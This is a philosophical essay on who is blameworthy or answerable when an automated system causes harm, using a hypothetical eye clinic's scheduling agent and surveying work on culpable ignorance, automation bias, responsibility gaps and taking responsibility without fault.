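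The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out an argument that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Nobody can decide at will what to believe, so people can be to blame for their ignorance only through something they did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away a manual. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act". As with any other wrong, they are to blame for a benighting act only if they knew it was wrong or are to blame for not knowing, and so on. According to this argument, blame must therefore trace back to something the person did while consciously believing that it was wrong.

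If the manager thought, "I really ought to ask about errors, but it would hold up the purchase", he knowingly did wrong and is blameworthy on Zimmerman's view. If the question never occurred to him, he isn't blameworthy unless some earlier knowing wrong explains why it didn't. This result is uncomfortable because a manager who gives no thought to his patients can escape blame, while one who thinks of them and gives in to impatience can't.

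Several philosophers accept most of the argument but deny that the belief has to be conscious at the time. A pilot who rushes through her checks may not be thinking about crashes, but she would mention them at once if someone asked why the checks matter. The manager is probably like her, since he would surely have said yes if anyone had asked him whether a clinic should find out how often its booking system makes mistakes. Zimmerman replies that a belief plays no part in a person's reasons for acting unless it is conscious. That seems wrong about ordinary life, since people walk to a park partly because they believe it is pleasant, without thinking so on the way.

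George Sher goes further, holding that a person can be blameworthy without any such belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew?* gives his conditions for ignorant wrongdoing. The person had evidence that the act was wrong, their failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to them, and the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are. In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is to blame even though she never chose to neglect it.

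These conditions count against the manager who never asked. He knew that the agent would handle messages from people with failing sight, and that software makes mistakes. Anyone who runs an eye clinic should see that the agent might mishandle one of those messages. If he missed this because he is the sort of person who finds a tidy diary more interesting than safety questions, the failure was his own in Sher's sense.

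Critics doubt that this connection is enough for blame. Neil Levy objects that a lapse can originate in someone's psychology without showing anything about how much they care. A different worry, raised in the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that "responsible" is ambiguous in Sher's examples. If we call a ferry pilot responsible for hitting a charted rock while daydreaming, we may mean that he should lose his licence or that we should think less of him as a friend, and these judgements may require different kinds of awareness. The worry applies to the manager too. The patient is entitled to ask why he never enquired, whatever was in his mind, but it is harder to say whether she should resent him.

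We can blame the manager without accepting all of Sher's view. He could have decided to email the vendor, whereas no one can just decide to remember a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms that require us to be aware of something from duties of inquiry, which require us to find out. The manager failed in a duty of inquiry, and he very likely had the background belief that he should inquire. That is enough to blame him on every view here except the strict one that requires a conscious thought.

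To be blameworthy, a deployer need not have foreseen exactly what he would fail to learn. Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, argues that blame for ignorant wrongdoing doesn't always depend on blame for the ignorance. Suppose a manager knowingly skipped the vendor's training session, aware that setting up the system carelessly could hurt urgent patients. He had no reason to expect the session's warning about a problem with sentences containing "if". He could foresee harm to an urgent patient, though not his ignorance of this problem, so on Yates's view he can still be to blame for the harm.

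### The manager whom the vendor misled

Now suppose the manager did ask, and the vendor told him that harmful errors happened once in a million changes, although its own tests showed one in 10,000. Based on the false figure, he should expect one harm in twenty years, and two weeks of checking every year would look excessive. Zimmerman would excuse him because he did not knowingly do wrong, and Sher would excuse him because he did not carelessly overlook any evidence. Both would instead hold the vendor responsible, since its staff knew the true rate. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that misunderstanding what a system can do contributes significantly to harmful incidents, and therefore recommends that developers and vendors invest in clear communication.

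But the manager loses this excuse if injuries recur. If the vendor's figure were true, the chance of a harm in a given year would be about 5%, and the chance of two or more only about 1 in 800. After the first injury, the manager has a reason to ask again. After a second in the same year, he is no longer justified in believing the vendor, and if he carries on, he is much like the manager who never asked.

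### People who rely on a system's output

The person who acts on a system's output often knows less about the system than the deployer does. Automation bias usually means relying too readily on such a system, either by following its bad advice or by overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the term for relying too little. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, so she missed an important one.

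The encyclopedia's main example of relying too much on computer systems is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that could track and target aircraft automatically. An officer on one of two nearby warships said that they called the cruiser "Robocruiser". The crews of both warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because their captains assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information.

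Automation bias explains the silence of the other ships, but not the mistake of the Vincennes' crew, who would have done better to trust the computer's data more. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported the Navy's finding that the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor, while the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that an operator matched a signal from another plane, still on the ground, to the airliner as it took off. Aegis did pick up the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer in charge of air defence kept to the military identification because Iranian military aircraft could transmit both kinds of signal.

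The captains nearby had some excuse, since it is usually sensible to defer to better equipment. But their own evidence conflicted with the cruiser's conclusion, and they could have reported it without claiming to be right. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described the leaked findings as blaming the operators. Blaming only the operators leaves out the people who decided how Aegis would present its data. They could have foreseen that sailors under fire would misread numbers, though they could not have foreseen this flight.

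Judges in several American states have relied on risk scores when deciding sentences and parole. In 2016 a civil society organisation compared the scores of 7,000 defendants with their later behaviour, and found that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that an interface people perceive as a legitimate authority can become a "moral buffer" that lets them distance themselves from their actions. A risk score could easily have this effect on a judge.

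Being unable to inspect the formula is a weaker excuse than it looks, because the organisation needed only the outcomes to discover how often the scores were wrong. A single judge could not have carried out that study, but the courts that adopted the scores could have commissioned one, and a judge could have asked whether one existed before giving a score much weight. On a related point, Rooksby (2009) thinks that "epistemic enslavement", meaning people's dependence on expert systems, is very common but does not automatically destroy anyone's intellectual or moral autonomy, so it is little help in deciding who is responsible for a disaster.

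### When deferring to a computer is reasonable

People routinely defer to doctors and accountants without giving up responsibility for their own lives. In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asks how far responsible people can defer to computers in the same way, and when doing so becomes abdication. He answers that it can be reasonable to defer to greater expertise, whether a person's or a machine's, but not to give up "background-oversight" responsibility. Whoever defers must be prepared to review from time to time whether the expert is doing the authorised job, and to withdraw the authority if not.

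The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kuflik distinguishes overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews. Patients, for example, seldom argue with each prescription, but they may change doctors if they keep getting worse. John Ladd is stricter where an error could be disastrous, and wants people to remain able to take back control. The clinic could use both kinds of oversight, with staff approving the riskiest 1,000 changes one by one and the manager reviewing the rest every few months.

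Automation bias threatens the first kind. If only one reviewed change in 250 would have harmed anyone, staff will soon expect to approve whatever they see, and the review may then prevent fewer than four harms in five. It would probably help if they read the patient's message before seeing the agent's interpretation. The second kind suffers from small numbers. With one or two harms in a quarter, the manager could not tell whether the agent was getting worse. He would do better to count all its misreadings, including the harmless ones. If one misreading in fifty did harm, the original five harms a year would imply 250 misreadings, and he would soon notice if that number doubled.

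In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Goodger summarises a more recent proposal that people should not normally use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless they are significantly better than humans. This is a sensible condition for switching the agent on, but it can't be the only one. If booking by hand would harm twenty patients a year, an unreviewed agent that harms five is much better than a human, yet a manager who skips the 83 hours of review still allows harm to four people whom the review would have protected.

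Kuflik's condition also requires that the manager be able in practice to withdraw the agent's authority. Kuflik warns that people magnify their own fallibility when they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs. After a few years the clinic may have no one left who knows how to run the diary by hand or which patients can't wait, and the receptionist will then find it very hard to use the off-switch on the screen.

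## The responsibility gap for automated decisions

If responsibility requires both control and foresight, and nobody at the clinic had enough of either, it seems to follow that nobody is responsible for the patient's loss of sight. Matthias argued for this kind of conclusion in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a device will do in normal use. An operator who has read it can predict the results, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A machine that learns in use disrupts this arrangement because no manual can describe everything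 it will do.

One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in a tall office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one. We can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

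1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. No one has enough control over some of the actions of a machine that changes its own rules while in use.
3. The machine is not responsible for those actions either.
4. So we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias says little about the machine's own responsibility, because he focuses on the people around it. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, since simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control or automated diagnosis.

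Matthias considers whether statistics could restore the missing control, for example if we knew that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses such figures in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. He dismisses them too quickly, since drivers have no guarantee against accidents and we still hold them responsible for how much risk they take. The same applies to the clinic's manager.

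The scheduling agent also fits the argument less well than the elevator does. It learns in use, but it may have had trouble with sentences containing "if" since the vendor installed it. If so, the vendor might have found the fault by testing, and learning in use did not contribute to the injury.

A deeper problem is that Matthias begins with two meanings of "responsible". Calling someone responsible may mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, which is close to answerability, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise them, which is close to blameworthiness. His premise about control is plausible for blameworthiness, but he gives no separate reason to accept it for answerability. In his example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias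 concludes that nobody is responsible. But NASA could surely ask the technician what happened, and ask the mission's managers why they were driving in a sandstorm.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but the reason doesn't justify the killing. If a human pilot did this, we would charge them with a war crime.

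Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer is a more natural choice, since officers who order artillery fire are responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it attacks. We could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and he argues that punishment requires a kind of suffering that could move us to sympathy or remorse.

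He then adds the premise that, in a just war, respect for our enemies requires that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A type of weapon violates this rule if it typically leaves nobody responsible, rather than only in an occasional accident. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, though he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

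The relatives' claim supports answerability more clearly than blame. An officer could tell them who sent the weapon, for what purpose and with what precautions, even if it would be unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choice of target. Sparrow's argument is stronger where he mentions prosecutions, because a war crimes trial needs someone to blame.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be fully responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. An officer who arms a child is responsible if the child kills civilians, because he knows what may follow and knows he will lose control of it. Most of us would probably agree, but an officer who sends children to fight has already done something terrible, so we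 can learn little from the example about a careful person who deploys a useful system.

In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that several common criticisms fail to rule out every use of autonomous weapons, and he looks to just war theory for a new basis for the objection. His original conclusion extends to the scheduling agent only if medicine has a similar rule. Hospitals do not act wrongly just because some patients suffer harm for which nobody is to blame.

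### Johnson's reply

Johnson (2014) answers both writers in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, which appeared in print in 2015. The paper defends the business ethicist Richard De George's claim that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage computers can be morally responsible for the results. A responsibility gap would be a counterexample to that claim.

Johnson argues that Matthias and Sparrow misunderstand how technology develops. They seem to assume that each technical advance leads naturally to the next, until engineers build machines that nobody understands. Research on the history and sociology of technology has found a much less orderly process, in which funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence what engineers make. For example, a 2012 report from the US Department of Defense suggested that future work would focus less on making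 robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. If a gap does appear, it will be because of choices people made. Johnson worries that treating the gap as inevitable will make people comfortable with it and distract them from designing better machines.

She then distinguishes deciding to use machines that no one can understand or control from deciding to accept that no one is responsible for what those machines do. The first decision doesn't commit anyone to the second. For instance, a town could allow driverless buses and still require the bus company to answer for every injury.

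Johnson uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who calls it "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be the public, a profession or a group of customers. Laws, job descriptions, professional codes and shared expectations establish these relationships, and the nature of a machine doesn't determine what they must be. In the future, people might hold manufacturers accountable, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that nobody is responsible. Johnson sees good reason to keep people accountable, because this puts pressure on developers to make their products safe.

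Her reply works well against the idea that complicated software makes human accountability impossible, but less well against Matthias's claim that holding people responsible would be unfair. Suppose the clinic required its receptionist to explain every mistake the agent made and pay a fine each time. This would fit Bovens's definition, but the receptionist would not deserve blame for a mistake that no one in that job could have caught.

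Bovens's definition suggests how accountability could be fair. It requires actors to explain their own conduct, and the manager controlled his decisions about the agent. The patient can question him about those decisions and judge him, and she might conclude that he did nothing wrong. Johnson's argument therefore supports holding the manager answerable, but it does not show that he or anyone else deserves blame.

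### After deployment

Johnson was writing about future machines and noted that nobody knew whether people would ever use autonomous cars. By October 2026, Utah had let an AI issue acne prescriptions under a plan that gradually reduces physician review. Her point that technology could have developed differently is not much help to someone injured by a system already in use, but it still matters for choices that remain open, such as whether the clinic should let its agent keep moving urgent appointments without approval.

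Johnson's distinction between the two decisions has held up better. Utah made both, permitting the AI to work with less supervision and making the company responsible for operating it. But the clinic's manager may have bought his agent without agreeing with the vendor on who would answer to patients. Johnson writes as though consumers and the public would have to accept an arrangement in which nobody is responsible, but in practice one can arise because nobody assigned responsibility.

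An article on AIhub uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations where systems' capacity to act has outrun the means of assigning responsibility and repairing harm. This vacuum is a failure of institutions, so better rules could fill it. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone, so his responsibility gap would remain even under good rules.

### Replies that reject a premise

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that no one has enough control. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he argues that a commander who can't control a particular harm by an autonomous weapon can still control the risk of that harm. The clinic's manager had this kind of control through the agent's settings. But this control makes him blameworthy only if he took too much risk, so a manager who kept the risk reasonably low would still not be to blame.

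Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also think that ordinary ideas about responsibility can deal with these cases. They distinguish arguments about how people cause a harm from arguments about what people can know, and hold that the causal arguments do not establish a genuine gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a compatible conclusion. Someone with epilepsy who drives despite knowing the risk is responsible for a crash during a seizure, even though they had lost control of the car. The chapter accepts that a gap may exist if no one could have foreseen the consequences.

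Like Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, others reject the premise that responsibility requires control. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they fully met that obligation. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him for an explanation, though he may have little to say except that he did his best and failed.

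Kiener supports this with an idea from Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and can't, the reason remains. You should take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver whose precautions failed should do the next best thing, and Kiener thinks this includes answering to the family. He offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

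With AI, many people can meet both conditions. Kiener imagines a car that speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet, and the car crashes. The engineer and the owner are both answerable, and neither one's part in the crash excuses the other. In the clinic, the vendor, the manager and probably the receptionist would all be answerable.

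This objection is convincing against Matthias, who counted the ability to explain oneself as a form of responsibility. It is weaker against Sparrow, who is concerned with blame and punishment. Kiener defines responsibility as answerability, and everyone in his car example may be blameless. Similarly, the clinic's patient could receive three honest explanations and still have no one to resent.

A few writers instead consider holding the machine responsible. Johnson discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that this will become more reasonable as robots learn to respond to praise and blame. She objects that his argument rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't show that they are.

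Daniel Tigard's reply is hard to place under any one premise. He argues that our practices of holding people responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon class him with philosophers who think that these practices determine who is responsible, whereas Sparrow and Himmelreich think that responsibility depends on capacities such as control. None of the seven authors that Oimann and Tollon examine both holds the practice-based view and believes in a gap.

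Tigard's approach faces the difficulty that practices of blame can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. The mock jurors who put part of the fault on an AI system may have made a similar mistake. Defenders of the approach can reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But they then have to say when it is fitting to resent a careful manager, and it is hard to see how they could do so without mentioning what he controlled and knew.

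### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has paid too little attention to the different kinds of responsibility that may be missing. A culpability gap occurs when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They think this is the gap Matthias and Sparrow describe, and point out that large organisations could produce it without learning machines.

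A moral accountability gap occurs when people can't explain their decisions to one another. For example, a doctor may rely on a diagnostic system whose reasoning she can't follow. Kiener could reply that the doctor can still explain why she trusted the system. Both points are right, since a patient may want to know why the doctor used the system and why it gave that diagnosis.

A public accountability gap affects citizens who want an explanation from a public body. Software can shift decisions from officials whom citizens could meet to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for American states who couldn't or wouldn't explain their systems' mistakes over welfare benefits. They apply Bovens's definition of accountability to this public kind, whereas Johnson applies the definition to technology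 in general. A public agency may have a forum to answer to, such as a legislature, but a private clinic may have only its patients unless a regulator or professional body takes an interest.

Finally, an active responsibility gap occurs when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. The manager who never asked about errors is an example. But this kind of gap usually gives us a reason to blame someone for the harm, as it does in his case.

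Some researchers have recently questioned whether "responsibility gap" is a useful concept. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that, depending on how we understand AI agency, the issue reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible agents. The clinic case is hard to reduce in this way. If the vendor, the manager and the receptionist were all careful, we could know exactly what each did and still find no one to blame.

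### Whether a gap would be bad

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to explain when these gaps occur and why they matter. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI may create gaps in blame but don't think these are new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took all reasonable precautions, and we accept that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if failures are as rare as the technology allows and the risk to each individual is as low as possible.

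Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But they object that people disagree about the standards of care for AI, whereas those for bridges are established. For example, reviewing the riskiest 2% of the agent's changes might be reasonable for a small clinic, but no long-standing professional rule sets that standard.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity. It argues that we can sometimes achieve both without blaming anyone. A programmer may be able to correct a fault without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more worried about the absence of blame, because people who expect to escape it have less reason to make their systems safe. This is a good reason to blame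 a careless vendor, but not to blame a vendor that had already done everything we could reasonably ask.

In 2016, John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but can find no suitable target. In 2022, he argued that some responsibility gaps are beneficial. Some choices are tragic because no option satisfies every competing moral claim. People may pretend that such a choice is easy, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the burden. Passing it to a machine spares everyone that burden, but only if we are willing to leave a responsibility gap rather than look for someone to blame.

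Danaher's argument has some appeal. If two patients urgently needed the clinic's only free slot, the receptionist might be relieved to let the agent choose between them. The manager should still explain the rule the agent used, so the benefit requires giving up blame but not answerability. But the argument gives us no reason to welcome what happened to the injured patient, who lost her slot because the agent misread her message, not because it faced a tragic choice.

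### Where a gap remains in the clinic

Most versions of the clinic case contain no gap in blame, because either the manager was careless or the vendor was dishonest.

Suppose instead that the vendor tested the agent thoroughly and published an accurate error rate. The manager had staff review the riskiest changes, and the receptionist did so carefully, but the review still didn't catch the error in this patient's case. Nobody would then deserve resentment for her injury. We could call this a responsibility gap or an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars. It differs from most accidents in that the manager expected about one such injury a year. He went ahead because booking by hand would have been worse, and he owes the patient an explanation of that decision.

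Since he can give that explanation, the careful version leaves no general gap in answerability. It may still be unclear why the agent mistook a conditional sentence for a cancellation. The vendor might find the cause by testing similar sentences. If it doesn't, the patient could learn why the clinic used the agent, what the clinic knew about the risk and what it will change, but not why the agent misread her message.

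## Taking responsibility without being at fault

In the careful version of the clinic case, nobody deserves blame for the patient's injury, yet most of us would expect the manager to write to her. We would expect something similar of Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Moral Luck* (reproduced by The Information Philosopher), Williams observes that the driver will feel differently about the accident from any spectator, even one beside him in the cab. His friends rightly try to comfort him, but we would have doubts about him if he accepted their comfort too readily, because "there is something special about his relation to this happening".

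Williams calls the driver's feeling agent-regret. Anyone can regret a child's injury, but people feel agent-regret only about their own actions, and it involves the thought that they might have acted otherwise. It often makes them want to do something for the victim. Williams suggests asking whether the driver's unease would end if he learned that an insurer had paid. If it would, he sees the accident as an outsider would, as a cost that somebody had to bear. That attitude is reasonable when a car is dented, but it would be disturbing in a manager whose patient had lost much of the sight in one eye, since money can't restore sight.

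Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, points out that Williams rejects only the idea that a rational person would never feel agent-regret. Williams never says that the driver ought to feel it on this occasion or owes anyone compensation. Susan Wolf and David Enoch go further than Williams.

### A virtue and a power

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, imagines two lorry drivers who have both put off having their brakes checked, which raises their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One of them hits and kills a child who runs in front of his lorry. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident, has his brakes checked and sleeps well. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame, because they differ only in luck. But we would be appalled if the first driver reacted as calmly as the second, and we would worry about the second if he had nightmares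 about someone else's accident.

Wolf describes a virtue that has no name, a readiness to answer for the effects of one's actions more widely than an impartial observer would require. People with this virtue offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it isn't clear that they were at fault. They may also offer to pay for one their child broke, or accept blame for harm done by an agency they run. We expect such an offer from the person who broke the vase, but if a bystander made it, we might admire it and still find it puzzling. Wolf values this readiness partly because it resembles generosity, and partly because it accepts that we affect one another by accident as well as on purpose. However, taking responsibility for ever more distant harms does not make someone more virtuous.

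Wolf's drivers are both slightly negligent, but she thinks the virtue applies to blameless people too. One of her examples is the head of an agency, who is much like the clinic's manager. She leaves it unclear whether the patient could demand anything of the manager, since we can't usually insist on generosity, even if we can hope for it.

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), Enoch argues that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty. He agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate but disagrees about what follows from it. On his view, people can make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for something they were not responsible for before, such as what their child did or an unforeseen result of their own actions. This is a little like making a promise, which creates an obligation by choice. Goetze explains that "responsible" here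 means, in effect, answerable rather than blameworthy. A penumbra is the pale edge of a shadow, and Enoch uses the word for events that are connected to our agency but not fully part of it.

Voyiakis doubts that we need a special virtue or power to explain what is wrong with a driver who says it wasn't his fault and asks about lunch. After a serious accident, we want people to examine their own part in it before they clear themselves, and this driver hasn't done so. That explains much of our reaction, but probably not all of it. Even if a thorough inquiry had already cleared him, we would still think badly of him if he refused to speak to the parents. Kiener holds that the family may be entitled to hear from the driver himself that he took care, even if they already know it.

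Voyiakis also suggests that good institutions could remove the need for people to extend their responsibility in this way. New Zealand has a public insurance scheme that covers the cost of accidents and protects people from personal liability for some of them. Such a scheme might pay for the patient's care, but she would still have to ask the clinic why it let software move her appointment.

### Three meanings of "taking responsibility"

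In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze describes Alex, whose teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery. He didn't encourage her, and he didn't drive her to crime by raising her badly. He nevertheless apologises to the victims and offers to help with their medical and repair bills, saying that he must take responsibility. Goetze distinguishes three things this phrase can mean:

1. **Accepting fault.** People admit that they are to blame. This would be a mistake on Alex's part, and Goetze thinks Wolf asks too much if she means that we should accept fault so widely.
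2. **Assuming obligations.** People take on duties they did not have before. Someone who volunteers to look after the department's coffee machine gives colleagues a right to complain if it is dirty. This is Enoch's sense.
3. **Fulfilling obligations.** People do what they already ought to do, as when a politician apologises for a harmful joke.

Goetze thinks Alex is fulfilling obligations. If Alex had instead treated the robbery as none of his business, and felt only what a sympathetic stranger would feel, his basic failure on Enoch's view would be not assuming an obligation to help. Goetze thinks it would be not helping, so the extra step of assuming an obligation is redundant in cases like this.

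Enoch anticipated this proposal. Suppose the lorry driver ought to visit the injured child in hospital several times. If he never goes, he has failed to take responsibility, whereas if he goes once and never returns, he has taken responsibility but failed to live up to it. Enoch argues that this difference disappears if the driver had the whole obligation from the start, since he neglects it in both cases. Goetze replies that the driver neglects all of his obligation in the first case and only part of it in the second.

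This reply seems adequate, though a driver who visits once may also lead the family to expect him back. A clinic manager who promises the patient a full explanation and then stops answering her emails likewise commits a new wrong, but that is no reason to think he owed her nothing before he promised. Goetze's view also suits the patient better, because she can ask for the explanation itself rather than complain that the manager has not yet made himself responsible for giving one.

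### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the child's parents to check that the cousin is unharmed, help clean up and apologise. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand something about being parents.

The parents did not pour the gravy and are not to blame for it. But how they raised the child has influenced what the child does, and nobody can say exactly how much of the outburst comes from them. Goetze calls this moral entanglement, which exists when someone's connection to another person or thing makes it unclear where their own agency ends. The relevant part of their identity, here being a parent, then gives them reasons to do much of what a person at fault would have to do.

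Entanglement comes in degrees. In the 2022 paper, strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones create only "pro tanto" reasons, which other considerations can outweigh. The strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity. Parents who refuse to do anything about the gravy therefore seem worse than a citizen who does nothing about a wrong committed by the state.

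The 2021 version of the scale is more detailed. Goetze considers Celia, whose country starts an unjust war that she did not vote for. If she emigrated long ago and has few ties left, she may owe nothing. If she lives there but ignores politics, she may have to assume obligations, as Enoch says. In the original case she already has obligations, which she fulfils by protesting and giving money to relief efforts. A version of Alex who told Betty to commit the robbery, and so shares the blame for it, is nearer the top of the scale.

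### Developers and their systems

To apply this to autonomous systems, Goetze borrows Johnson's idea of the intentionality of artefacts. Developers set a system to respond to inputs in certain ways, so their agency mixes with its behaviour and the boundary between the two becomes unclear. Goetze thinks this is true even of machine learning, since developers choose the training data and the reward function, which scores the system's attempts, and decide when training has succeeded. Their professional role also connects them to the system, because they are usually in the best position to anticipate harm and correct its causes.

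Johnson used the same idea to show that people remain responsible for what their computers do. Goetze accepts that perhaps no one is blameworthy but argues that developers must still take responsibility. The idea may serve Goetze's purpose better than Johnson's, because a by-product of training that nobody chose, such as the clinic agent's misreading, illustrates the unclear boundary between what developers did and what their system did better than it illustrates a designer's intentions.

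Goetze's main case is a drone that kills a child, and no human is clearly to blame. The developers, the military personnel and the policymakers may all have to apologise, offer compensation to the family or community, and explain what happened. The developers should adjust the system to prevent similar deaths and review how they build such systems, or perhaps stop making weapons. Developers are also entitled to some credit when their systems do good, as parents are when their children do.

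Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, extends the account to deployers. When a bank uses software to decide on loans, both the developers and the bank employees who deploy and maintain the software are entangled with it. These employees should make themselves available to explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and do what they can to fix them. If no one can explain how the software decides, they should replace it.

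The clinic's manager would therefore owe the patient an apology, an explanation, some help with the consequences and a safer way of booking urgent appointments. Most of this is plausible, but the rule about replacing unexplainable systems is too strict. If booking by hand would harm more patients than the agent does, replacing the agent would injure people for the sake of an explanation. The manager should look for a system that is both safe and explainable, but he can keep the safer one until he finds it.

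### Identity and uncertainty as sources of duty

If entanglement grows with how much a role matters to a person's identity, a manager who cares about his patients may owe them more than one who regards the clinic as an investment. This is awkward, since indifference should not reduce what anyone owes. Goetze's treatment of Celia partly confirms the worry, because when she ignores politics she does not start out with the obligations, though she may have to take them on.

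The 2021 paper provides the basis for a reply. Goetze takes from Enoch the idea that circumstances can morally require us to think of ourselves in certain ways. Parents must think of themselves as parents when their child hurts someone, whether or not they feel like it. Similarly, the manager ought to think of himself as the person in charge of the clinic when one of its patients loses her sight. Goetze also considers how much a person's own actions contributed to the outcome, and the indifferent manager bought the agent and switched it on just as the caring one did. But if the duty depends on the manager's role and what he did in it, how central the role is to his sense of himself seems not to matter. Goetze would have to give up that part of the scale or limit it to ties people did not choose, such as nationality.

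A more serious problem is that a duty arising from uncertainty about one's agency should end when the uncertainty does. If I'm not sure whether I left the gas on, I should check, but once I know I didn't, I no longer have that duty. Suppose the vendor proves that the misreading came entirely from the agent's training data, and that nothing the manager did to the settings affected it. It is then clear that his only part in the injury was deploying the agent with reasonable care. If he still owes the patient an apology and an explanation, uncertainty can't be what created that duty.

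Williams's driver raises the same difficulty. Goetze counts him as entangled with his past self because he may wonder what he could have done differently. But even though we already know that he drove the lorry and was not at fault, his relation to the child still seems special.

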